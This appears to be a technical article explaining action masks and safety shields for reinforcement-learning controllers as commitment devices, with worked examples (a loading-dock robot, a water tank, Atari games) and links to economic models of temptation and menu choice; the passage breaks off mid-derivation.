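# Action Masks and Shields as Commitment Devices for Learned Policies

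## Background: planners, learned policies and restricted action sets

An action mask is a list that strikes out some of a learned controller's options before the controller picks one. Take a robot that carries parcels across a raised loading dock. A program that learned by trial and error steers it, and on most of the dock the program can pick "forward", "left" or "right". In the squares along the edge, the engineers have struck out "forward". The program cannot pick it there, however high it scores. (A shield does a similar job, but computes the forbidden actions from a model of the dock and a written safety requirement.)

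Engineers routinely restrict learned controllers like this, and they often measure better performance afterwards. This should be surprising, because the best action on a short list cannot beat the best action on a longer list that includes all the same actions. A robot that always picked the best available action would never drive off the edge, so removing "forward" there would gain it nothing. If the restriction also covered a square where "forward" was the quickest way to the van, the robot would do worse. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter of the social theorist Jon Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound*, is about cases where people do have a motive to discard options. It treats these cases as exceptions, because most people would rather have more money and more jobs to choose from, and at first sight nobody could have such a motive.

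The robot on the loading dock is an exception because it does not choose perfectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that learning algorithms can settle on poor behaviour without any diagnostic sign. Someone who expects bad choices can sometimes do better by restricting the available actions in advance. But removing an action to prevent a mistake also rules it out when it is the right choice, and it is difficult to tell which effect is larger.

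### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from interacting with an environment. The usual mathematical description of the environment is a Markov decision process (*Learning to Play*, 2026). It has a set of states s, a set of actions A(s) available in each state (economists call such a set a menu), a probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that P and r depend only on the current state and action. For the robot, a state is the square it stands on. The reward is 10 for delivering the parcel, −100 for falling off, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else.

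A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A reactive policy maps the current state to an action without looking ahead when it acts. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the robot's second move from now adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the return.

V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. Suppose the robot is at the edge and only one route leads on from either side, so later choices do not matter. "Left" delivers the parcel on the second move and has a value of 9. "Right" is a detour that delivers it on the fourth move, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. "Forward" has a value of −100.

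The advantage of an action, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. It therefore depends on the policy as well as the action. If the policy picks among the three moves at random, V is −27.9, and even the detour has an advantage of about +35. Removing "forward" raises the average to 8.1 and lowers the detour's advantage to −0.9, though the detour itself has not changed.

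A learner has to estimate these values by trying actions, including ones that look inferior so far. This is called exploration. A greedy rule always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The ε-greedy rule does so with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores, usually by choosing at random from the whole list. The softmax rule gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where a lower "temperature" τ concentrates the choice on the actions with the highest estimates. When ε-greedy explores, it ignores the estimated values, so it is as likely to choose the drop as the detour. Softmax almost never chooses the drop when its estimates are right, but can choose it often when they are wrong.

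Here is the expected return at the edge for three choosers, the last of which has a bad estimate.

| Chooser | With "forward" | Without "forward" |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the truly best action | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1, correct values | 5.31 | 8.91 |
| Softmax, τ = 1, "forward" wrongly valued at 8 | −17.09 | 8.74 |

The mask doesn't improve the perfect chooser's score, but it raises the score of the softmax chooser with the bad estimate by almost 26 points. If the engineers had masked "left" by mistake, the perfect chooser's score would have dropped from 9 to 7.29.

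### Cached values and looking ahead

Bad estimates have many sources. One of them lies in the way fast controllers store what they have learned. A model-free controller keeps a single number for each action in each state, its long-run value, and acts by comparing the numbers. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this caching. A model-based controller keeps predictions of what each action leads to next, and chains them together when it has to act, which amounts to searching a branching tree of possible futures. ("Model" here means the transition probabilities and the rewards. Economists, Rawat points out, use the word for a specification of preferences, beliefs and constraints, which causes a good deal of confusion between the fields.)

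Tree search and cached values lead to different behavior when an outcome loses its value. Daw and colleagues start from experiments in which hungry rats learn to press a lever, which releases a food pellet, and then to enter the food magazine and eat it. The experimenters next make the food less desirable, either by feeding the rat beforehand or by pairing the pellets with illness, and watch whether it still presses. They deliver no food during this test, so the rat cannot learn anything new from the outcome. An animal that searched the tree would press less, because the lever leads to a pellet it no longer wants. An animal that relied on a cached value would keep pressing, because that value doesn't record which outcome the pressing produces. After moderate training, rats press less. After extensive training with one lever and one food, they press as before, though with two actions and two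 foods even extensively trained rats stay sensitive to the change.

Having both controllers is useful because each is accurate where the other is poor. Tree search uses experience efficiently, since one new fact about a transition immediately changes the value of everything upstream of it. But it takes time and memory, and in practice each further step of search adds error. Cached values are quick to read but slow to learn, and they are out of date after a change. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever controller is less uncertain about an action. They simulated both controllers, measuring uncertainty by the variance of each estimate, and reproduced the qualitative pattern of the rats' behaviour, though they did not fit the model to numerical data. In the simulation, tree search controls behaviour early in training, cached values later control the lever press, and tree search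 stays in control in the task with two foods. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited evidence about where the brain arbitrates between the controllers, but the computational trade-off applies to machines regardless.

The robot can fail the way the overtrained rat does. Suppose that until last week a ramp ran from the edge down to the van, so driving forward delivered the parcel at once, for a return of 10. The ramp is now gone, but the cached value of "forward" is still 10, against 9 for "left", so a greedy robot drives off the edge. If it is still learning, it has to fall at least once to correct that value, and if the engineers froze its values before deployment, the error is permanent. A component with a current map needs to look only one move ahead to find the drop. It can then rule out "forward" and let the cached values decide among the remaining moves, without the longer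 search needed to work out whether left or right is quicker.

In the rat model, the more certain controller supplies the value. A mask instead splits the decision, ruling out some actions and leaving the policy to choose among the rest. Ruling out disastrous actions usually takes less foresight than finding the best one. The policy does not have to come from model-free learning. A reactive policy trained to imitate a slow search has the same weakness once the search is no longer running.

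Daw and colleagues insist that both of their controllers pursue the same goal. They contrast this with an idea from economics, in which an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. Learned policies can fit either description. Some share the planner's goal but get the values wrong, while others have learned to pursue something else, such as the next reward alone. The reasons for restricting these two kinds of policy differ.

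### Commitment devices

Removing options ahead of time is an old trick. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, but he knows the song will make him want to steer toward them. So he has his crew tie him to the mast beforehand and orders them to hold course whatever he does.

A commitment device is an arrangement of this kind, made in advance, that removes later choices or makes them costlier. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, separate the two halves of that definition. A "soft" device changes the incentives, for instance through a penalty for non-compliance. A "hard" device prunes the action space, as an invading army does when it burns its boats and can no longer retreat. A mask is hard in this sense. Its soft counterpart would be a penalty in the reward, and the difference matters in practice,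 because a penalty works only on a chooser that responds to it. A policy with frozen values will ignore a new penalty until somebody retrains it, whereas a mask binds on the next move. (Economists draw the line elsewhere. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, count a forfeited interest payment as hard too, and keep "soft" for devices with mainly psychological costs.)

Dafoe and colleagues also say that conditional commitments are typically much harder for one party to construct alone than unconditional ones, probably because they bind that party to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. This is much less of an obstacle for software. The rule "no 'forward' in the edge squares" is a commitment conditional on the state, and it takes a few lines of code if the program can tell which squares are on the edge.

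The philosopher Bruno Verbeek reports a stricter definition from Elster's work. An agent commits herself if she acts now to reduce her later alternatives to a proper subset of what they would otherwise have been, and if doing so is easier and less costly than making the preferred choice later without it. Under the second condition, the mask would have little point if retraining the robot to avoid the edge cost less and worked as reliably.

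### Who binds whom

On the dock, the policy chooses actions, and the planner, the human or machine supervisor within the system, decides which actions the policy may choose from. These two components operate at the same time, whereas Ulysses at the mast is one man at two times. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes a similar model, the "planner-doer" model that Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published in 1981. It divides a person into a planner, who cares about lifetime utility, and a doer, who cares only about the present. These two selves coexist, whereas earlier work by Robert Strotz had set a current self against a future self. The planner can restrain the doer through willpower, which takes effort, or impose rules that narrow the doer's discretion.

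Arguably, this is no longer self-binding. Bryan and colleagues reserve the term "commitment device" for arrangements in which the person is the source of her own risk, and exclude attempts to control a spouse or a neighbour. Elster came to have similar doubts about constitutions. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people only ever try to bind others. He calls it too stark, but concedes that it is closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The planner on the dock is probably more like Ulysses putting wax in the rowers' ears than Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The arrangement is still a commitment only in its timing, since the planner decides before the situation arises and gives up the chance to judge the case when it comes.

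Separating the planner from the learned policy settles how to judge a commitment, which is hard to do for people. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, who starts a ten-mile training run after signing a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. A rational Rachel would be indifferent to the contract at best, and with even slight uncertainty about the run she would refuse to sign. If she does sign, economists disagree about how to judge it. Some hold that Rachel chooses correctly in her circumstances both before and during the run, and others treat one of the two choices as a mistake. For the robot, engineers can use the planner's reward as the standard, so a mask succeeds if it raises the policy's expected return under that reward.

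Even with a fixed standard for judging outcomes, the planner can be misinformed. Bryan and colleagues point out that Rachel in mid-run may well know more about how hard running is for her than Rachel at home did, and a contract based on a wrong estimate can leave her worse off precisely because it holds her to her plan. The same can happen on the dock if someone puts the ramp back and nobody updates the planner's map. "Forward" would then deliver the parcel at once, and the cached value of 10 would be correct again, but the mask would still hold the robot to a value of 9.

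## How masks and shields restrict a policy

A mask acts at the end of a policy's calculation, just before the policy draws an action. Most learned policies with a finite list of actions are neural networks that output one raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax rule turns the logits l₁, …, lₙ into probabilities:

π(aᵢ|s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

A network has a fixed number of outputs, so engineers can't delete an action in one state and restore it in the next. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual workaround. The program replaces the logit of every barred action with a large negative number M, such as −1 × 10⁸, before applying the softmax. In floating-point arithmetic, exp(M) rounds to zero, so each barred action gets zero probability and the remaining actions share what it would have had.

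Their example has four actions, each with a logit of 1.0 and so a probability of 0.25. Barring the third action replaces its logit with M, which changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. M has to be far below zero, because with M = −5 the third action would still come up about once in 1,200 draws.

In general, if B is the set of barred actions, each remaining action ends up with the probability

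π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / (1 − π(B|s))

where π(B|s) is the total probability that the policy gave to B. All the surviving probabilities grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. On the loading dock, the softmax chooser that overrated "forward" picked left, forward and right with probabilities of about 0.65, 0.24 and 0.12. With "forward" masked, it picks left and right with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and "left" is still about 5.5 times as likely as "right". The mask removes one mistake and leaves the policy's ranking of everything else alone, including any mistakes in it.

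A greedy policy takes the highest-scoring action still allowed, since it has no probabilities to redistribute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this case by defining a shield as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions and requiring the shielded policy to keep its original choice whenever that choice is in the set.

In games, the rules often determine which actions to bar. Huang and Ontañón mention the strategy game Dota 2, where the full list has 1,837,080 actions and most are impossible at any given moment (a player without enough gold can't buy an item, for instance). Masking these actions removes no usable option, since the game would have discarded them anyway. Choosing which actions to bar is harder when an action is possible and its harm comes several steps later.

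### Computing a shield from a specification

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, work out the allowed actions from a description of what must never happen and a description of what the environment can do. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, a controller decides whether the inlet valve is open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Nobody knows beforehand how heating costs depend on the water level, so the policy has to learn this.

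The engineers write the requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. "G" means "at every step" and "X" means "at the next step". The tank's limits are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), and half of the valve rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, whenever an open valve closes, it stays closed for the next two seconds. These are all safety requirements in the technical sense, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment in a run and nothing later can undo it.

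Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the run step by step and stores just enough information to determine whether the requirements still hold. For the valve rule, it stores the current setting and how recently that setting changed. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the water level can move. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) express this in whole litres, with the new level equal to the old level plus the inflow minus the outflow. The inflow is 1 or 2 if the valve is open and 0 if it is closed, and the outflow is 0 or 1.

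The two automata define a game between two players, the "system" and the "environment". Each position in the game is a pair of states, one from each automaton. In position g, the environment picks an observation l, such as the current range of the water level, and the system answers with an action a. The next position is δ(g, l, a). The system loses if the play ever reaches a violation. Treating the water as an opponent means assuming the worst about everything the controller doesn't control.

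The winning region W is the set of positions from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. A simple procedure finds it. Start with every position that isn't itself a violation. Delete any position where, for some observation, every available action leads outside the set. Some of the remaining positions may now have lost their last good action, so go through them again, and stop when a pass deletes nothing. The shield then allows

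λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

that is, every action that keeps the game inside the winning region. For the tank, the game has 602 positions and the whole computation takes less than a second.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opens at 94, in the worst case the level rises to 96, then 98, then 100, and the tank overflows. From 93, the level would reach at most 99 before the valve could close. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank holding 3 litres.

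A check that looked only one second ahead would miss this. Opening the valve at 94 raises the level to 96, which is legal and still two seconds from the limit. But the three-second rule then prevents the only remedy, which is closing the valve. The deletion procedure works backwards from the overflow and finds the bad decision three seconds earlier. A reactive policy with no memory of past overflows cannot detect the problem at level 94.

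Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way always allows at least one action and interferes as little as possible. The first property holds because every position in W has, by definition, at least one action that stays in W for each observation. The argument for the second is roughly that the shield bars an action only if the environment could respond to it in ways that the abstraction permits and that force a violation in finite time. Another tank could fit the abstraction and match everything observed so far, but give every permitted response some positive probability. In that tank, taking the action creates a real chance of a violation, no matter what the policy does afterwards. The abstraction can't rule out that this is the actual tank, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety.

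This is a strong result about safety, but it shouldn't be mistaken for a result about return. "As little as possible" means relative to the abstraction and with no tolerance for risk. In Waga and colleagues' version of the tank, the two possible inflows and the two possible outflows are equally likely. Opening the valve at 94 then causes an overflow only if all three seconds bring two litres in and none out, which happens one time in 64. The shield bars the action all the same, even if opening the valve there would save energy. (Probabilistic shields, which accept a small stated risk, could let it through.)

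The guarantee also holds only if the abstraction covers everything the real environment does. Suppose a faulty valve lets in three litres per second, a rate the abstraction excludes. The game then enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, which counts as a permanent win for the system. The mathematics requires this because the system only has to cope with environments that fit the abstraction. But it also means that the shield stops blocking any actions once it detects behaviour outside the abstraction. Anyone deploying a shield should probably treat that state as an alarm.

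### Lists and overrides

A "preemptive" shield supplies the list λ(g, l) before the policy picks an action, so it is in effect a mask that software computes. A "post-posed" shield checks the action after the policy picks it, passes it on if it keeps the game in W, and otherwise executes a different one.

A shield that gives the policy a list of safe actions has to check every action, and the policy has to be able to take the list as input. A shield that overrides unsafe actions can stop at the first safe action it finds. It also works on a trained policy that doesn't take a list as input, which helps if the engineers can't or won't retrain. With either design, a policy that is still learning should receive the shield's internal state as well as the environment's, unless the requirement is simple enough that the shield needs no memory. Otherwise, the policy might be unable to distinguish a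 water level of 50 when the valve is free to move from the same level when it isn't.

When a shield overrides a policy's action, it needs a safe action to execute instead. In the basic construction, this is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues also propose letting the policy rank several actions. The shield then executes the first safe one, and substitutes its own action only if every ranked action is unsafe.

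The choice of fallback can affect return considerably. Here are the expected returns for two of the choosers on the dock, both of which overrate "forward". "Stop" means the robot stays put for one step and then chooses again.

| When the policy picks "forward" | Greedy, "forward" valued at 10 | Softmax, "forward" valued at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| It can't: a mask leaves "left" and "right" | 9.00 | 8.74 |
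| Override with the next action in its ranking | 9.00 | 8.80 |
| Override with "right" | 7.29 | 8.39 |
| Override with "stop" | 0.00 | 8.47 |

Stopping is a decent fallback for the softmax chooser, which soon draws a different action, but a bad one for the greedy chooser. The robot picks "forward", stops, is still in the same square with the same values, and picks "forward" again, so it never falls but also never delivers anything.

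In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid to a goal, then put obstacles across the route it had learned. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it halted in front of them for good and so never reached the goal.

The proposed remedy is to plan which safe action to substitute. When the policy's next few moves fail the safety check, the program makes a temporary copy of the action values for nearby squares. It updates the copy by simulating moves with the shield on, which lowers the value of routes the shield would block. The agent still got caught in a loop with a prediction horizon of zero, but it found the new route with a horizon of one. Its paths were then about 6% longer than the shortest possible, averaged over several starting squares.

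The simple fallback of stopping and waiting can also do better than the predictive shield. In a second grid, a gate on the learned route opened at the third time step. The agent that stopped and waited took the optimal path, while the predictive shield's paths were again about 6% too long. Jin and colleagues point out that this was luck, and that the agent should have gone around if the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later.

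### Looking ahead with a model

Synthesizing a shield requires an abstraction of the environment, which is often unavailable. Waga and colleagues learn one during training by fitting an automaton to the agent's own experience, and they regularly rebuild their "dynamic shield" from it. The standard fitting algorithm treats two situations as alike unless the data contradict this, so the shield blocked many safe actions early in training. Their variant requires more evidence before merging two situations, and the shield allows actions that the agent has never tried. The agent can therefore keep exploring, but the shield will not block a danger that resembles nothing in the data the first time it occurs.

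Each time the policy proposes an action, a lookahead shield simulates a few steps from the current state instead of building the whole game. It vetoes the action if the simulation goes badly. The division of labour is the same as in the ramp example.

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) applied the idea to video games. The policies were networks that other researchers had already trained with algorithms such as DQN and IQN, which learn action values without a model. The shield uses the game emulator as its model. Before each move, it searches for continuations of H steps that contain no unsafe state. Among the actions that start such a continuation, it picks the one the policy scores highest. If there are none, it executes the policy's original choice.

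A shield that looks H steps ahead may have to check up to nᴴ continuations when there are n actions. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so looking five steps ahead could mean checking almost 1.9 million continuations. In practice the shield usually checks far fewer, because it first tries the policy's own plan and searches for alternatives only if that plan fails.

The shield did well on what Giacobbe and Kroening call shallow properties, whose violations always trace back to the last ten frames or fewer. In the game Assault, for example, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, and briefly holding fire prevents this. All the unshielded agents let it overheat. With H = 5, DQN and IQN satisfied all the shallow properties from all 30 starting positions, without retraining. But DQN violated 26 of the study's 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield. In Bowling, the ball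 misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused it, which is too far ahead for a practical search. Average scores rose only marginally with the shield.

A shield with a short horizon can let the water tank overflow. If it looked only two seconds ahead, it would let the valve open at level 94, since 96 and 98 are both legal. A second later, it could find that every continuation it has to plan for ends in an overflow, and it would hand control back to the policy. This doesn't break the bounded guarantee, which only requires a safe continuation where one exists.

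Most real systems don't come with an emulator that engineers can rewind, so *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a learned one. The method builds on DreamerV3, which learns a compressed model of a game from its screen images and trains a policy inside that model. The policy is reactive when it plays, but it isn't strictly model-free. The method adds a predictor of safety violations and a backup policy that tries only to avoid them. The user only has to label each state as safe or unsafe.

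For each proposed action, the program samples 512 imagined futures of 15 steps, in which the policy keeps acting as usual. Separately trained safety critics estimate the danger beyond the fifteenth step, which extends the effective horizon to 30 steps. The action goes through if at least 99% of the futures are safe, so six unsafe ones trigger the backup policy. The target is a 90% chance of staying safe, and the other nine percentage points are a margin for error in the estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli derive how many samples such an estimate needs when the model is learned. By their formula, 512 samples keep the error within the margin with a probability of only about 75%, assuming the model's one-step predictions are very accurate.

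The shielded version committed fewer violations during training than plain DreamerV3 in each of five Atari games. Its best score was higher in three games and equal or nearly equal in the other two. These results come from single runs, and they don't separate the effect of blocking actions from the shield's effect on learning. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the scores rose because staying safe and scoring points mostly go together in these games.

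The two designs run different tests. Suppose the parcel robot proposes a harmless move toward the edge, but its policy would drive it over the edge two moves later. The emulator search finds that a safe continuation exists and allows the move. The design that samples the policy's own future finds a fall and vetoes the move, even though the shield could have stepped in later. This second test blocks more good moves as the policy gets worse.

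Later work instead checks whether a backup policy could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) does this for continuous control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. The backup is a simple linear controller that can keep the system safe indefinitely within a certain region of states. The learned policy may act only if the backup could then return the system to that region within N steps without passing through unsafe states. The learned dynamics model also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, so the test covers a widening range of possible trajectories rather than a single prediction.

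The outcome then depends on the backup. On Hopper, a simulated robot that is supposed to hop forward without falling, the verified region was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and collected the full survival bonus, but the learned policy never acted, so the return came entirely from the backup.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the most recent version, also learns the backup policy. At step t, the shield estimates the risk of ever violating the requirement if the task policy acts now and the backup takes over afterwards. It accepts the action if the risk is below an allowance ε_t, and the allowances add up to no more than a total budget ε. As the backup improves, the set of acceptable actions grows toward the largest set certifiable within those allowances. The risk estimate can come from a known model, a model built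 from visit counts, or a value table learned directly from experience without a model. Averaged over five runs, a variant built on DreamerV3 scored higher than the 2023 method on the submarine game Seaquest while keeping violations low. Dividing the budget among the steps remains difficult. An equal split is simple but usually makes the shield stricter than necessary.

### Masks for continuous actions

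A speed or a steering angle isn't chosen from a list, so there are no individual logits to overwrite. Suppose the robot now chooses a speed from −1 to 1 metre per second and holds it for one second. If the edge is 20 centimetres ahead, the allowed speeds run from −1 to 0.2. One option is projection, which replaces a forbidden speed with the nearest allowed one. A proposed speed of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and a proposed 0.1 stays as it is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents projection as the continuous counterpart of an action mask.

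*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes three alternatives that reshape the whole range of choices. All three assume the allowed set is convex, meaning that any point between two allowed actions is also allowed.

The ray mask pulls each action toward the centre c of the allowed set:

a′ = c + (λ_allowed(a) / λ_all(a)) · (a − c)

Here the two λ's are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the boundary of the allowed set and to the boundary of the full action space. On the dock, c is −0.4. In the forward direction, the allowed set ends 0.6 from c and the full range ends 1.4 from c, so the mask multiplies every forward deviation from c by 0.43. A proposed speed of 0.3 becomes −0.1. But a proposed speed of 0.1, which was already safe, becomes −0.19, and the robot backs away from the edge instead of moving slowly toward it. A policy that trains with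 the ray mask can learn to compensate. Adding the mask to a frozen policy would distort good choices as well as bad ones.

The generator mask requires the allowed set to be a zonotope, a convex shape that consists of all the points c + Gβ, where c is the center, G is a matrix and each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. The policy outputs β, and the mask computes the action c + Gβ. For the robot, this is v = −0.4 + 0.6β, and β = 1 always gives the highest velocity allowed in the current state.

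The distributional mask is the method most similar to the masked softmax. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the allowed set and scales up the rest so that it integrates to one, which preserves the relative likelihood of the allowed actions. The resulting distribution has no simple sampling formula in several dimensions, so Stolz and colleagues sample from it with a random walk inside the allowed set. The computation this requires grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

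They trained agents on four simulated tasks: reaching a goal around an obstacle (Seeker), stabilising a quadrotor in two and in three dimensions, and walking under a cap on total motor power (Walker2D). For comparison, they included an unmasked agent and an agent for which the program replaced forbidden actions with random allowed ones. The table gives the mean return after training and the computing time relative to the unmasked agent's.

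| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 2.5 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 | 2.7 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 | 1.6 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run | about 170 |

All the masks beat the unmasked agent, but in Walker2D the unmasked agent could hardly take a step, because the simulation ended an episode as soon as the agent exceeded the power cap, and more than 92% of the possible actions exceed it. When Stolz and colleagues removed the cap, an ordinary agent did slightly better than the one with the ray mask, and it almost always used actions that the cap would have forbidden. So the cap slightly reduced return, and the mask made it possible to learn under the cap.

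Masking's advantage over random replacement is less consistent. It is large on Seeker and Walker2D but close to zero on the quadrotors. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking does better when the allowed set isn't too small a share of the action space. The shares on Seeker (about 70%) and the quadrotors (25 to 28%) fit this suggestion, but Walker2D shows the largest advantage with a share of only about 8%.

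Requiring a mask to be convex can rule out useful actions. A robot facing a pillar can pass it on the left or the right but can't drive straight ahead, so its allowed headings form two separate ranges. A single convex mask can cover only one of them, so the robot can't pass on the other side even when that way is quicker.

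## What a smaller action set is worth to the planner

The value of a set of actions depends on who chooses from it. Economists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly in cases where the same person picks the set and later chooses from it. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) imagine someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning, when she isn't hungry and prefers a vegetarian lunch, but craves a hamburger by lunchtime. The value to her of a vegetarian restaurant depends on what she expects to happen at one that serves both dishes. A planner that expects a policy to choose badly has much the same problem, and most of the economists' formulas carry over.

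### Perfect, uncertain and tempted choosers

Let u(a) be the value of action a to the planner, and V(A) the value of handing over the menu A. If the chooser is perfect and shares the planner's values,

V(A) = max u(a), over the actions a in A.

A perfect chooser judges a menu by its best option. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, adding everything in B to A makes no difference to her, and removing options can't help her. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, a 2025 paper, restricts the actions of an optimal policy over many steps. Because the smaller set can't improve on the full set, the paper estimates only the loss, which it bounds using the worst regret in any single state.

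Uncertainty makes long menus more attractive still. Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction. The main aisle is always worth 10. The side aisle is worth 12 when it's clear and 4 when a forklift is in the way, and each happens half the time. If the robot sees the forklift and chooses perfectly, the main aisle alone is worth 10, the side aisle alone is worth 8, and the two together are worth 11. In general, with p(s) as the probability of situation s,

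V(A) = Σₛ p(s) · max u(a,s), over the actions a in A.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who like a menu at least as much as any of its subsets and may strictly prefer the union of two menus to either one. He showed that such a person behaves as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes. The robot's uncertainty is about a forklift, but the same calculation applies, and an extra option never does harm.

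Extra options can harm the planner when the later chooser wants something else. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who weights future pleasures by how far away they are. Unless he discounts at a constant rate, the relative weights shift as the dates approach, and tomorrow he abandons the plan that is best today. If he foresees this, he can precommit by ruling out options or arranging a penalty. Strotz himself had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. The person can also plan consistently, by choosing the best plan that he will actually follow. A planner with an unreliable robot can likewise mask the edge, or leave the policy alone and send the robot only on jobs that stay away from the edge.

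If the later self maximises v, the menu is worth

V(A) = u(a*), where a* has the highest v in A.

Ties go to the action with the higher u. The greedy robot from the loading dock fits this formula, with its cached values as v and the true values as u.

Gul and Pesendorfer allow for someone who resists temptation but finds it unpleasant:

V(A) = max [u(a) + v(a)] − max v(b)

Both maxima run over the whole menu. She picks the action with the highest u + v, and the cost of self-control is the highest v on the menu minus the v of the action she picks. Say the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A vegetarian restaurant is then worth 10 and a hamburger stand 4. A restaurant with both is worth max(10, 7) − 3 = 7. She orders the vegetarian dish there too, but resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 3, so she prefers a menu without it.

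Their formula rests on an axiom they call Set Betweenness and three standard ones. If she likes A at least as much as B, then the union of A and B ranks between the two. Adding tempting options can make a good menu worse, but combining two menus never produces something better than both. The robot at the junction violates this axiom, since the two aisles together were worth 11, more than either was worth alone.

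### A chooser that varies from one occasion to the next

A typical learned policy isn't perfect, and it doesn't always make the same mistake either. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, analyse a version of Strotz's model that fits it better. In the random Strotz model, the planner doesn't know which later self will turn up. Chance draws a utility function w from some distribution, the self with that w picks its favourite action from the menu, and the planner averages u over the draws:

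V(A) = E[u(a_w)], where a_w has the highest w in A.

A softmax policy is a chooser of this kind. Adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and taking the action with the highest total gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Each draw of noisy logits is one w. When a mask removes an action, the policy takes the highest remaining total, which gives the same probabilities as renormalising the softmax over the remaining actions. The ε-greedy rule is also such a chooser, because w is usually the policy's estimated values and otherwise a random ranking.

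The later self can be a different person from the planner. Dekel and Lipman remark that any model of control rights has something of this form, because an agent has to value the choices he expects another agent to make under given constraints. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) models a principal who ranks the menus she might delegate. It characterises when one principal always faces higher costs of delegation than another in terms of how much more she values commitment.

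Averaging over sufficiently smooth noise also prevents the jumps that Strotz's formula allows. Suppose the greedy robot values "left" at 9 and its estimate for "forward" rises from 8.99 to 9.01. The value of the menu then falls from 9 to −100. Such jumps can happen whenever the chooser is nearly indifferent between actions that the planner values very differently.

Dekel and Lipman prove that if a random Strotz model fits a ranking of menus, the ranking determines u up to its scale and zero point, and determines how likely each later preference is. Their proof needs menus that can include lotteries between outcomes. If an engineer's rankings of possible masks follow the model, they therefore imply a specific forecast of how often the policy will pick each action from each list, which she can check against the policy's logs.

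### When removing an action pays

For a policy with renormalised probabilities, a short calculation shows when a mask helps. Suppose one decision ends the episode and the planner knows what every action is worth. With the whole menu, the policy earns its average V = Σ π(a)u(a). Masking action b takes its contribution out of the sum and scales up the rest:

V′ = (V − π(b)u(b)) / (1 − π(b))

Subtracting V gives the change:

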